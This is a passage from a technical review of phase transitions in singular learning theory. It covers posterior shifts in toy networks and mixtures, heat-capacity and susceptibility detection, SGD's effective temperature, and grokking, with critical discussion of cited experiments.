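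| Loss gap | $\Delta\lambda$ | Crossing $n_c$ | Width, as a share of $n_c$ | Variation between data sets, as a share of $n_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 4,170 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 671,000 | 7% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 671,000 | 0.07% | 1.9% |

Making $\Delta\lambda$ a hundred times larger sharpens the jump, whereas making the loss gap a hundred times smaller delays the jump until there is far more data but hardly sharpens it. Because $\lambda$ cannot exceed $d/2$ under a positive prior, $\Delta\lambda$ can grow without limit only across a sequence of models with ever more parameters. Calling the jump in a fixed model a first-order transition is therefore an analogy, which is good when $\Delta\lambda$ is large and loose when it is only 1 or 2.

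### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the predicted crossing with posterior samples from a small network. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$ as a reconstruction of the inputs. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Each column of $W$ corresponds to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one solution, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon.

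| Solution | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The hexagon's $\lambda$ is $3/2$ higher than the pentagon's because representing the sixth input pins down three more parameters, two weights and a bias. Its arrows are also longer, so the Gaussian prior gives it about 1/16 of the pentagon's density, which adds a constant 2.75 nats to its free energy. Chen, Lau and colleagues calculate that the two free energies cross at 601 examples. Without this constant from the prior, they would cross at about 445.

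They then sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size and sorted the samples by the number of corners. The shift from pentagons to hexagons occurred between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against reading much into the results there.

The prediction matches the samples only if the sampler used the full squared error, which is the loss reported in the table. The stated likelihood uses half the squared error, and with that factor the same calculation puts the crossing near 1,320.

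### Carroll's ReLU networks

One can also hold $n$ fixed and vary the loss gap by changing the true function. Carroll did this in a 2021 master's thesis, which Carroll summarizes in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, and in an account of the experiments written in 2023. The model was a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden units. The true function was the sum of two such units,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta - \tfrac13\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta - \tfrac13\big).$$

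As $\theta$ increases from 0 to $\pi/2$, the weight vectors of the two units rotate towards each other. At $\pi/2$ they coincide, and a single unit of twice the size can produce the whole function.

For each value of $\theta$, Carroll ran HMC four times with 20,000 samples per run. He combined each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one vector and counted how many samples fell into each of two classes. In the first class, both vectors had a length near 1, so both units were in use. In the second, one vector had a length near 2 and the other was near zero, so the network effectively used one unit.

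At $\theta = \pi/2$ both arrangements can reproduce the truth, but very few samples used both units equally. The one-unit class had already become more common at $\theta \approx 1.26$, where the true units still point about 36° apart and no one-unit network can match them exactly. Near $\pi/2$ the one-unit network has only a slightly higher loss, and its lower complexity more than compensates, so its local free energy is lower. A one-unit network needs five parameters and a two-unit network needs nine. Standard theory doesn't define $\lambda$ here, because the kink in the ReLU function makes the loss non-analytic, but Watanabe proved a bound for ReLU networks that uses half these counts, 2.5 and 4.5, as the penalties.

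The prior may also have contributed, since it was a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The one-unit class remained dominant when Carroll widened the prior, but the sampler became unstable, so this check is weak. At intermediate angles, a growing share of the samples fell into neither of the two classes, which makes the location of the switch approximate.

In a second experiment, the true network had three units with weight vectors 120° apart, and Carroll increased the length of one vector from 1 to 3. At length 1, the vectors sum to zero, and reversing all three leaves the function unchanged once the biases are adjusted. Both arrangements reproduce the true function at that length, but the original one had more posterior probability. Carroll suggests that the two may have the same learning coefficient and differ only in lower-order terms.

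The reversed arrangement lost its remaining probability at a length of about 2. Carroll classes this as a second-order transition, but the physical analogy is weaker here than in the first experiment. The reversed arrangement never had the lower free energy, so its disappearance hardly affects the total free energy. In physics, by contrast, a continuous transition makes a higher derivative of the total free energy singular.

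## Transitions driven by temperature or prior, and how to detect them

Changing the prior or the temperature can also move the posterior from one solution to another, even when the data stay the same. The best-understood case is a mixture model with more components than the true distribution has. The prior on the component weights determines whether the surplus components empty out or duplicate the others.

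### Surplus components

Suppose each data point records several rolls of one six-sided die. The model has two dice, and for each data point it uses the first with probability $a$ and the second with probability $1-a$. If a single die produced all the data, the model can reproduce the true distribution in two ways. One die can match the true die while the other has zero weight and arbitrary face probabilities, or both dice can match the true die, with any value of $a$.

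The usual prior for $a$ is the Dirichlet distribution, which for two components is proportional to $a^{\alpha-1}(1-a)^{\alpha-1}$. It is uniform at $\alpha = 1$. Smaller values favour unequal weights, and larger values favour equal ones. For dice with $L$ sides and $a \le 1/2$, Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*, show that the excess loss near the truth lies between constant multiples of

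$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\delta_\ell^2 + a^2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}u_\ell^4,$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is the error in the weighted average of the two dice and $u_\ell$ is the error of the first die alone. The first sum is quadratic in $L-1$ directions, so it adds $(L-1)/2$ to $\lambda$. The second term vanishes if the first die has no weight or if it matches the truth. The prior probability that $a^2$ is below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^{\alpha/2}$, and the probability that $\sum u_\ell^4$ is below $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^{(L-1)/4}$. For a product, the smaller exponent counts, and therefore

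$$\lambda = \frac{L-1}{2} + \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{2},\,\frac{L-1}{4}\right).$$

For six-sided dice, $\lambda$ is 3 under a uniform prior, rises to 3.75 at $\alpha = 5/2$, and stays there for larger $\alpha$. Below this threshold the posterior gives one die almost no weight, and above it the posterior makes the two dice identical. For coins the threshold is $\alpha = 1/2$. According to *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012), a posterior exactly at that threshold concentrates where the two sets of solutions intersect.

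Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, prove a general rule for components with $d$ parameters each. If every $\alpha$ is below $d/2$, the total weight of the surplus components shrinks at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If every $\alpha$ is above $d/2$, at least two components merge and each keeps substantial weight. They recommend small values of $\alpha$ because merged components are hard to interpret. The data don't determine which components merge or how they share their weight.

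### Gaussian mixtures

For Gaussian mixtures, Watanabe and Watanabe (2006), in *Stochastic Complexities of Gaussian Mixtures in Variational Bayesian Approximation*, derive a similar formula for the variational approximation. The data have $M$ dimensions, the model has $K$ components with unknown means and weights, and the truth has $K_0$ components. The variational free energy then exceeds the true distribution's loss on the data by at most $\lambda_{\mathrm{VB}}\log n$ plus a constant, where

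$$\lambda_{\mathrm{VB}} = \begin{cases}(K-K_0)\,\alpha + \dfrac{MK_0+K_0-1}{2} & \text{if } \alpha \le \dfrac{M+1}{2},\\[2ex] \dfrac{MK+K-1}{2} & \text{if } \alpha > \dfrac{M+1}{2}.\end{cases}$$

The proven lower bound is weaker when the true distribution has more than one component. But in simulations with $K_0 = 2$, up to five fitted components and $\alpha = 1$, the measured coefficient agreed with this formula in one and ten dimensions.

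The approximation's threshold is $(M+1)/2$, whereas Rousseau and Mengersen's result gives $M/2$ for the exact posterior. They differ because the approximation treats the assignment of data points to components as independent of the parameters, and penalizes each parameter almost as if the assignments were known. The table gives the resulting penalty for one surplus component, as a multiple of $\log n$.

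| | Cost of emptying it | Cost of duplicating another | Threshold for $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | $\alpha/2$ | $M/4$ | $M/2$ |
| Variational approximation | $\alpha$ | $(M+1)/2$ | $(M+1)/2$ |

In one dimension, with $\alpha$ between $1/2$ and 1, the exact posterior therefore duplicates a component that the variational approximation empties. So an approximation can change both the phase one sees and the value of the free energy.

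Kariya and Watanabe (2019), in *Testing Homogeneity for Normal Mixture Models*, follow the switch in more detail. Their model has one component fixed at a standard Gaussian and a second with unknown mean and weight, and the data come from the fixed component alone. If the approximation assigns $n_1$ of the $n$ points to the second component, its free energy exceeds that of the one-component model by

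$$\alpha\log n + (1-\alpha)\log n_1,$$

up to a bounded term. Below $\alpha = 1$ this is smallest when $n_1$ stays bounded, and above $\alpha = 1$ when $n_1$ is a fixed share of $n$. The share of points in the second component therefore jumps from almost nothing to a finite fraction.

### A kink in λ

The learning coefficient is continuous at the threshold, but its slope can change. In the dice example, the slope changes from $1/2$ to 0. (One formula in Watanabe and Watanabe's 2022 paper omits the term $(L-1)/2$ below the threshold, which would produce a jump, but their main theorem includes it.) Continuity holds in general for this kind of prior. After resolution of singularities, $\lambda$ is the smallest of finitely many ratios $(h_j+1)/2k_j$, and $\alpha$ enters only the numerators, linearly. So $\lambda$ is the minimum of finitely many linear functions of $\alpha$, which is continuous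 even where its slope changes.

This is a first-order transition in the physical sense, because the first derivative of the free energy jumps at the kink. Differentiating $-\log Z$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives the posterior mean of $-\log a(1-a)$, apart from a constant. This mean is about $\frac12\log n$ in the emptied phase, where the smaller weight is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and stays bounded in the duplicated phase. The two phases are not fully separate, though, since their solution sets cross and no high-loss barrier lies between them.

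Unlike the jump between solutions as data accumulate, this transition becomes sharp in a fixed model. Its effective size is $\log n$, because subtracting $nL_n(w_0)$ from the free energy and dividing by $\log n$ gives a quantity that converges to a function of $\alpha$ with a kink. Since $\log n$ grows slowly, the transition also sharpens slowly. If we ignore constant factors, the odds of emptying rather than duplicating are $n^{(\alpha_c-\alpha)/2}$, where $\alpha_c$ is the threshold. With 10,000 examples, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:9 as $\alpha$ increases by about 0.95. With a hundred million, the same change still takes an increase of about 0.48.

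### Symmetry breaking and continuous transitions

In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. The standard example is a magnet, which has no overall magnetization above its critical temperature. Below that temperature, it becomes magnetized in one of two opposite directions even though its energy function is symmetric between them, which is called spontaneous symmetry breaking.

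A model with one parameter can have the same energy function. Let the data be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the model's mean be $w^2$. If the true mean is $\mu$, the loss in excess of the truth is

$$\tfrac12(w^2-\mu)^2 = \tfrac12w^4 - \mu w^2 + \tfrac12\mu^2.$$

Lev Landau's theory of magnets uses the same combination of $w^2$ and $w^4$. If $\mu$ is negative, the only minimum is at $w = 0$. If $\mu$ is positive, there are two minima, at $\pm\sqrt\mu$, which move away from zero continuously as $\mu$ grows. The lowest excess loss is $\mu^2/2$ for negative $\mu$ and zero for positive $\mu$. Its first derivative is continuous at $\mu = 0$, but its second derivative drops from 1 to 0. The free energy per example converges to this function, apart from the entropy of the true distribution, which is the same for every $\mu$. The model therefore has a continuous transition in the limit of infinite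 data, with the true mean as the control parameter. The value of $\lambda$ is $1/4$ at the transition and $1/2$ on either side.

The symmetry does not break if the prior treats $w$ and $-w$ alike. The exact posterior then gives both minima the same probability at every $n$ and $\beta$, and the mean of $w$ is always zero. A sampler that gets stuck near one minimum can make the symmetry look broken. Both $|w|$ and $w^2$ are therefore useful order parameters, because each has the same value at the two minima.

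### True distributions close to a singularity

The change in $\lambda$ at a single point describes only the limit of infinite data. With $n$ examples, nobody can distinguish a true mean of zero from a nonzero mean much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. In 2003, Watanabe and Amari studied true distributions at a distance of about $1/\sqrt n$ from a singularity.

In the model with mean $w^2$, write the true mean as $\mu = c/\sqrt n$ and the sample mean as $(c+z)/\sqrt n$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. Apart from a constant, the energy is then

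$$H = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt n\,w^2 - c - z\right)^2.$$

After rescaling $w$ by $n^{1/4}$, the sample size disappears, and the behaviour depends only on $c$. Integrating numerically at $\beta = 1$, with a smooth prior that is positive at zero, gives the expected Bayes error:

| $c$ | True mean for 10,000 examples | $n$ × Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
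| 3 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| ∞ | – | 0.50 |

The two ends are the values of $\lambda$ at the singularity and away from it. The error changes smoothly between them, but not monotonically. It first falls below both, because the posterior favours small means and the true mean is small. At $c = 3$ the same bias increases the error, because the data do not yet outweigh it.

### How averages respond to temperature

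Researchers usually look for transitions by measuring how strongly some quantity $f(w)$ responds to a small change. Its posterior average at inverse temperature $\beta$ is

$$E_\beta[f] = \frac{\int f\,\varphi\,e^{-\beta H}\,dw}{\int \varphi\,e^{-\beta H}\,dw}.$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to $\beta$ brings down a factor $-H$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}E_\beta[f] = -E_\beta[fH] + E_\beta[f]\,E_\beta[H] = -\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(f,H).$$

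This holds for any model, regular or singular, as long as the averages exist. Samples at one temperature are enough, as with the heat capacity, which is the case $f = H$.

A susceptibility instead measures how the average of $f$ responds when we add a small term $-hf$ to the energy, as a magnetic field does when $f$ is the magnetization. The derivative of $E_\beta[f]$ with respect to $h$ is $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(f)$, which Plummer uses to locate transitions in temperature. The covariance formula limits how fast the average of $f$ can change with temperature, since a covariance is never larger than the product of the standard deviations, here those of $f$ and the energy. But a large variance of $f$ doesn't imply that its average is changing quickly with temperature, because $f$ may vary independently of the energy.

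### Plummer's three experiments

Plummer sampled posteriors with HMC over several orders of magnitude of $\beta$ and tracked one order parameter in each of three models. For a symmetric mixture of two Gaussians with means $\pm\mu$, it was the average of $|\mu|$. For reduced-rank regression it was the second singular value of the fitted matrix, which is zero when the matrix has rank 1. The third model was a network with ten hidden units. Each unit has an amplitude $s_j = |a_j||w_j|$, the product of its outgoing and incoming weights, and the order parameter was

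$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ units have the same amplitude and the rest have none. As $\beta$ rose, the second singular value fell towards zero and $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ decreased. In all three models $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(f)$ had a peak, which Plummer interprets as a sign that the posterior was reorganizing.

Such a peak can occur without any reorganization. Take a Gaussian model with variance 1 and unknown mean $w$, a standard Gaussian prior, and $n$ examples whose sample mean is zero. The posterior is a single bell curve at every temperature, with variance $1/(1+n\beta)$. For $f = w^2$,

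$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(f) = \frac{2\beta}{(1+n\beta)^2},$$

which rises from zero, peaks at $\beta = 1/n$ and falls again. The peak marks where the data begin to outweigh the prior. Plummer's regression and network experiments also track a non-negative quantity that shrinks as the data gain influence, so their peaks could have the same origin. Plummer gives no sample sizes and doesn't test how the peaks change with the size of the problem.

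Two of the interpretations also conflict with Plummer's own definitions. Plummer requires an order parameter to depend only on a model's predictions, so that redundant parameters cannot affect it. But splitting one hidden unit into two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, can raise $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ from 1 to 2 without changing the predictions. Plummer also writes that the mixture posterior concentrates on one of its two modes as $\beta$ increases, but an exact posterior with a symmetric prior cannot do this, because $\mu$ and $-\mu$ give the same predictions.

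### The Bayesian specific heat

Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, in *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning* (2015), looked for transitions in the heat capacity, which they call the Bayesian specific heat. Their model is a sum of bell-shaped bumps, each with an unknown height, width and centre. The true function had two bumps, and each of 100 data sets contained 101 points with noise of standard deviation 0.001. They used exchange Monte Carlo, which runs simulations at many temperatures at once and swaps states between them, making it easier for the cold simulations to cross barriers.

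For a model with two bumps, the specific heat had three plateaus with abrupt changes between them. On the first, at the highest temperatures, the data barely constrained the bumps. On the second, both of the model's bumps described a single inferred bump, the singular pattern of a redundant mixture. On the third, the posterior had two distinct bumps. A one-bump model showed only the first change, which Tokuda and colleagues attribute to the prior. The free energies of the two models crossed near the second change. Tokuda and colleagues conclude that detecting two bumps takes an effective amount of data, $n\beta$ divided by the noise variance, of about 10,000. For 101 points, this is equivalent to assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

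This is better evidence than a peak alone, because the posterior samples show different solutions on different plateaus and the model comparison changes at the same place. The experiment gives an optimistic estimate of the data needed in practice, because the actual noise stayed at 0.001 while the assumed noise varied. It therefore leaves out most of the random variation that data with noise of 0.1 would have.

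### When a peak is a transition

A peak in heat capacity is not enough to establish a phase transition. For example, a system with only two states, whose energies differ by $\Delta$, has no phase transition, but its heat capacity peaks at 0.44 when $T = 0.42\,\Delta$. The system stays in the lower state at low temperature and is about equally likely to be in either state at high temperature, so its energy changes mainly between these extremes. Physicists call this peak the Schottky anomaly.

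The peak is taller when there are many more high-energy states. It reaches 12.9 in the earlier toy system, which has one frozen state and a thousand liquid states of energy 5. To tell whether such a peak marks a transition, we have to enlarge the system. The table compares $N$ independent copies with a system whose $N$ units must all freeze or melt together, giving one frozen state and $1000^N$ liquid states of energy $5N$.

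| Units $N$ | Peak heat capacity per unit, independent units | Peak heat capacity per unit, units that switch together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 119 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 1,193 |

If the units are independent, the peak per unit keeps the same height and width as $N$ grows. If they switch together, its height grows in proportion to $N$ and its width shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, as expected near a first-order transition. Peaks usually grow more slowly at a continuous transition.

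More data alone cannot provide this test in a learning machine. With averaged losses, only $n\beta$ matters, so a hundred times as much data moves a peak to a $\beta$ a hundred times smaller without changing its height or its width on a logarithmic scale. The crossing between two solutions at 4,170 examples, where the mean energy drops by 37 nats, contributes about $37^2/4$, or 340, to the heat capacity, which is a tall peak but does not grow with more data if the model is fixed. To look for a true transition in temperature, Plummer or Tokuda and colleagues would have to repeat their experiments on a sequence of larger models, with more hidden units or more bumps.

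### Susceptibilities of language models

Researchers who study language models have instead perturbed the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, consider a posterior proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-n\beta L(w)}$, where $L$ is the loss averaged over the data distribution. If a small share $h$ of the data comes from another distribution, with loss $L'$, then $L$ changes to $L + h(L'-L)$. The calculation that gave the covariance identity now gives

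$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}E[f]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f,\,L'-L).$$

Here $L'$ can be as specific as the loss on one token (a word or part of a word) in one context. For $f$, Wang and Murfet choose a part of the network, such as an attention head, hold all other weights at their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises as that part's weights vary. To estimate $\chi$, they sample those weights near their trained values and compute each sample's loss on the chosen token and on ordinary data, without retraining the network on altered data.

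A negative $\chi$ means that disturbances to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on that token even more. Extra copies of the token would therefore constrain the head more tightly. Measuring $\chi$ for many heads and tokens gives a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs, each linking a pattern in the data to a pattern across heads. Wang and Murfet report that in 2025 Baker and colleagues applied this method to a language model with 3 million parameters. The second pair linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit, a group of heads that predicts how a repeated sequence will continue.

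Wang and Murfet use the relation in reverse. They choose a change $d\mu$ in the averages of several such quantities $f$ and solve for the change in the data that should produce it:

$$dh = \chi^\dagger\,d\mu,$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix. For the induction circuit, the answer is to re-weight tokens according to the second data pattern. Giving more weight to the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit made it form earlier in training, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. The pseudoinverse divides by the strength of each link, so for weakly linked patterns it also magnifies errors in the estimates.

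In a second experiment, small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Because both have the same loss, the learning coefficients determine which one the posterior favours, so Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise one coefficient more than the other. The most effective were strings that almost nest or have almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining on suitably modified data changed how many networks learned each algorithm.

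The explanation in terms of $\lambda$ needs a qualification, because re-weighting the training examples does not change the exact $\lambda$ of a solution that has exactly zero loss on every one of them. If the examples' weights are multiplied by positive, finite factors, the new loss stays between constant multiples of the old one. Re-weighting can still change an estimate of $\lambda$ at finite $n\beta$, which also reflects how steep the loss is. Steepness affects the posterior too, but it changes the odds by a constant factor instead of a power of $n$. Examples of a new kind can raise $\lambda$ itself if nearby parameters make errors on them that the old data did not reveal.

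The prediction also concerns the posterior, but Wang and Murfet trained their networks with SGD. They hypothesise that SGD finds solutions the posterior favours, and count the success of their interventions as evidence for this.

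## Temperature and transitions in networks trained by gradient descent

Singular learning theory describes a posterior, but researchers usually train networks with SGD. Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every step of gradient descent, samples exactly from a tempered posterior in the limit of small steps and long runs. SGD's noise is different, and SGD may also stop too early or get stuck.

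### Langevin dynamics

Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, writes one step with learning rate $\eta$ as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L_n(w_t) + \xi_t,$$

where each coordinate of $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $2\eta/(n\beta)$. Imagine many copies of the network, each with its own noise. When $\eta$ is small, the density $\rho$ of the copies follows the Fokker–Planck equation,

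$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = \nabla\cdot\left(\rho\,\nabla L_n + \frac{1}{n\beta}\nabla\rho\right).$$

The first term moves copies downhill, and the second spreads them from crowded regions into emptier ones. If $\rho$ is proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n}$, then $\nabla\rho = -n\beta\rho\,\nabla L_n$, so the two flows cancel at every point and the density stops changing. This density is the tempered posterior under a uniform prior. Levine covers other priors by adding $-\log\varphi$ to the energy $n\beta L_n$. For a Gaussian prior, this is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

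Finite steps cause a small error. For the loss $hw^2/2$, they multiply the stationary variance by $1/(1-\eta h/2)$, an increase of about 5% when $\eta h = 0.1$.

### The temperature of SGD

SGD is noisy because it estimates the slope from a batch of $b$ examples. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, write the covariance of this error as $D(w)/b$, where $D(w)$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. If $D$ were $c$ times the identity matrix everywhere, SGD with small steps would be Langevin dynamics with

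$$\frac{1}{n\beta} = \frac{c\,\eta}{2b}.$$

The effective temperature therefore rises with the learning rate, falls with the batch size, and doesn't depend on the number of steps or examples. In a posterior at $\beta = 1$, the temperature that applies to the average loss is $1/n$, so it falls as data are added, but under SGD with fixed settings it stays constant. For the two regions whose free energies crossed at 4,170 examples, SGD with $c = 1$ and batches of 100 would reach the same crossing at a learning rate of about 0.048, and adding data would not change that rate.

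In real networks, SGD's diffusion matrix $D$ is far from a multiple of the identity. Chaudhari and Soatto measured $D$ in small networks trained on images and found that its rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. They prove that SGD's stationary distribution still minimizes an average energy minus temperature times entropy, but that energy matches the loss only if the noise is the same in every direction and at every point in weight space.

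Under SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $b$, a weight in a direction with curvature $h$ and single-example gradient variance $d$ has stationary variance $\eta d/(2bh)$ and mean excess loss $\eta d/(4b)$, so each direction has its own temperature. Near the best parameter of a correct regular model, $d$ equals $h$, so the steepest directions have the highest temperature. If moving in some direction changes no prediction on any example, the gradient noise in that direction is zero. Langevin dynamics would still diffuse along it, but SGD does not move. In singular models, much of the volume that lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$ lies along such directions.

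Noise that varies with position affects the weights even where the loss is flat. If the noise variance is four times as large in the left half of a region as in the right half, the weights spend 80% of their time in the right half. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, every single-example gradient is zero, so SGD stops at the first exact fit it reaches.

Unequal noise can also make the weights circulate, which cannot happen in equilibrium, where every movement is as frequent as its reverse. Chaudhari and Soatto prove, under an assumption about the force that drives the circulation, that SGD's most likely paths are closed loops. They also trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs and found slow oscillations in the weight changes. Random jitter around a minimum would not produce these oscillations, but a slow drift from unfinished training might.

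### Metastable states

A state is metastable if the weights stay in it for a long time even though another region has lower free energy. The time to escape over a ridge of height $\Delta H$ grows roughly as $e^{\beta\Delta H}$ (Arrhenius's law). With 4,170 examples, a ridge of 0.01 nats per example has a total height of about 42 nats, which makes this factor about $10^{18}$ at $\beta = 1$. More data slow the escape of a Langevin sampler at $\beta = 1$ because $\Delta H$ grows with $n$. For SGD with fixed settings, the exponent does not change as $n$ grows.

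### Polygons during training

Chen, Lau and colleagues also ran SGD on the small network whose posterior moves from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. They trained it on 1,000 examples, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005, starting near a square. The loss stayed on long plateaus and then dropped suddenly. Each plateau matched one of the 18 families of critical points (where the slope of the loss is zero) that they had catalogued. About a quarter of the 30 runs moved between plateaus.

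The table lists four of these arrangements. A "spare bias" belongs to an input that the network does not represent. Setting it to $1/12$, the input's average value, lowers the loss slightly.

| Arrangement | Loss | $\lambda$ | Observed in SGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one positive spare bias | 0.1042 | about 5 (estimated) | yes |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | yes |
| Pentagon, positive spare bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | yes |
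| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | no transition from the pentagon |

Chen, Lau and colleagues observed eight kinds of transition, all of which lowered the loss and raised the estimated $\lambda$. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that for every such transition, there is a sample size at which the posterior shifts between the same two arrangements. For the move from square to pentagon, the free energy formula puts this shift at about 380 examples. They find support for the hypothesis in six of the eight kinds. The other two would shift at sample sizes too small for the formula to be reliable. Some estimates of $\lambda$ for very degenerate arrangements were negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient. They attribute this to the sampler's settings and trust only the ordering of the estimates.

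The hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because whenever one arrangement has a lower loss and a higher $\lambda$ than another, their free energies, taken to the two leading terms, must cross at some $n$. Neither arrangement has to hold much of the posterior at the crossing. For example, by the same formula, the pentagon with a positive spare bias overtakes the plain pentagon at about 1,600 examples, where the hexagon is already more than a hundred million times as probable as either.

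The converse, that every transition in the posterior also occurs in training, fails, since nobody has seen SGD move from pentagon to hexagon, the posterior's main transition. For the 1,000 examples in these runs, the formula gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, so a run that ends at a pentagon is in a metastable state. Chen, Lau and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation, because they hypothesise only that transitions in training have counterparts in the posterior, and a high barrier can keep SGD from reaching the hexagon.

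### Grokking as an equilibrium transition

In grokking, a network first fits its training data while doing no better than chance on test data, and much later it suddenly generalizes. The standard task is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network trains on part of the table of $p^2$ sums.

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) studies networks with one hidden layer, trained by Langevin dynamics until equilibrium, so its results describe an actual posterior. In the first task, the target is a linear function of $w^*\cdot x$ plus a small cubic term. The order parameter is the overlap $w\cdot w^*$ between one hidden unit's incoming weights and the target direction. When the input dimension $d$ is large, the negative log-probability of the overlap is $d$ times a fixed curve, so the units' overlaps concentrate at the curve's lowest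 points.

At first the lowest point is at zero. Then two more points, near $1$ and $-1$, become equally low, and some units move there while others remain at zero. In the last phase, no units remain at zero. The middle phase covers a range of settings instead of a single setting because each unit that moves reduces the remaining error, so moving another reduces it by less. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a closed container, where each droplet that forms lowers the pressure on the rest.

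The theory places the first transition where

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}$$

reaches about 30.2. Here $N$ is the number of hidden units, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\sigma_a^2$ sets the size of the outgoing weights. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 units, $u$ reaches 30.2 at $\sigma^2 = 0.18$. In ensembles of 200 networks, the cubic term began to appear at about that noise level, and more sharply as the team enlarged the problem. An infinitely wide network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the same term.

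In the calculation for modular addition with $p = 401$, the mixed phase runs from $\sigma^2 = 0.227$ down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range. But the calculation assumes training on all $p^2$ sums, which leaves none for testing, and the approximation used for both tasks removes the gap between training and test error. The transition also occurs as the noise, amount of data or width changes, rather than over training time. The results are good evidence that what a network learns can change through a first-order transition, but they don't explain why generalization comes late.

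A true transition should become sharper in larger systems. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* by training one transformer design on addition modulo different primes $p$, with 50 random seeds per setting. They measured how much of the variation in the network's internal representation lay in its five largest directions. This measure rose when the share of the addition table used for training reached about 0.4, and the rise was steeper for larger primes. The largest variance between seeds also kept growing with $p$, and a power law fitted this growth much better than one simple curve that levels off.

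The evidence on the type of transition is mixed. At the two largest primes, a ratio of moments called the Binder cumulant became negative, as it would if two phases coexisted, but the runs did not split into two groups. The variation also comes from different random starts, so it is not a thermal fluctuation.

### Grokking and the learning coefficient

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues use $\lambda$ to determine which solution the posterior prefers, and treat when SGD moves to that solution as a separate question. They trained networks of 1,024 squaring units on addition modulo 53, with 100 seeds. While training accuracy stayed nearly perfect, the estimated $\lambda$ rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. They conclude that the network moves from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one with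 a lower $\lambda$.

Their closed formulas do not give this ordering. With $K$ hidden units, a memorizing network with frozen hidden features has $\lambda$ of at most $pK/2$, or 27,136 here. The formula for a generalizing network gives $K(3p-1)/2$, or 80,896. The two are not directly comparable, because the first counts only outgoing weights and the second assumes that the network uses all its units in distinct ways. The generalizing network would have the lower value if it used at most 343 distinct units. For now, the conclusion that $\lambda$ falls rests on estimates made during training, when the weights may not be at a minimum.

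This transition also runs in the opposite direction to those in the polygon experiments. If the generalizing solution has a lower $\lambda$ and no higher loss, the leading terms give it a lower free energy than the memorizing solution at every large $n$. The two free energies then never cross, so this kind of grokking would be a training transition without a Bayesian antecedent, and the delay would have to come from the training dynamics.

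Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, hypothesized by analogy with Arrhenius's law that the delay is proportional to $e^{\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(F_i-F_j)}$, where $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the free energies before and after grokking. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the table modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the delay fell as the free-energy difference rose, with a low $R^2$.

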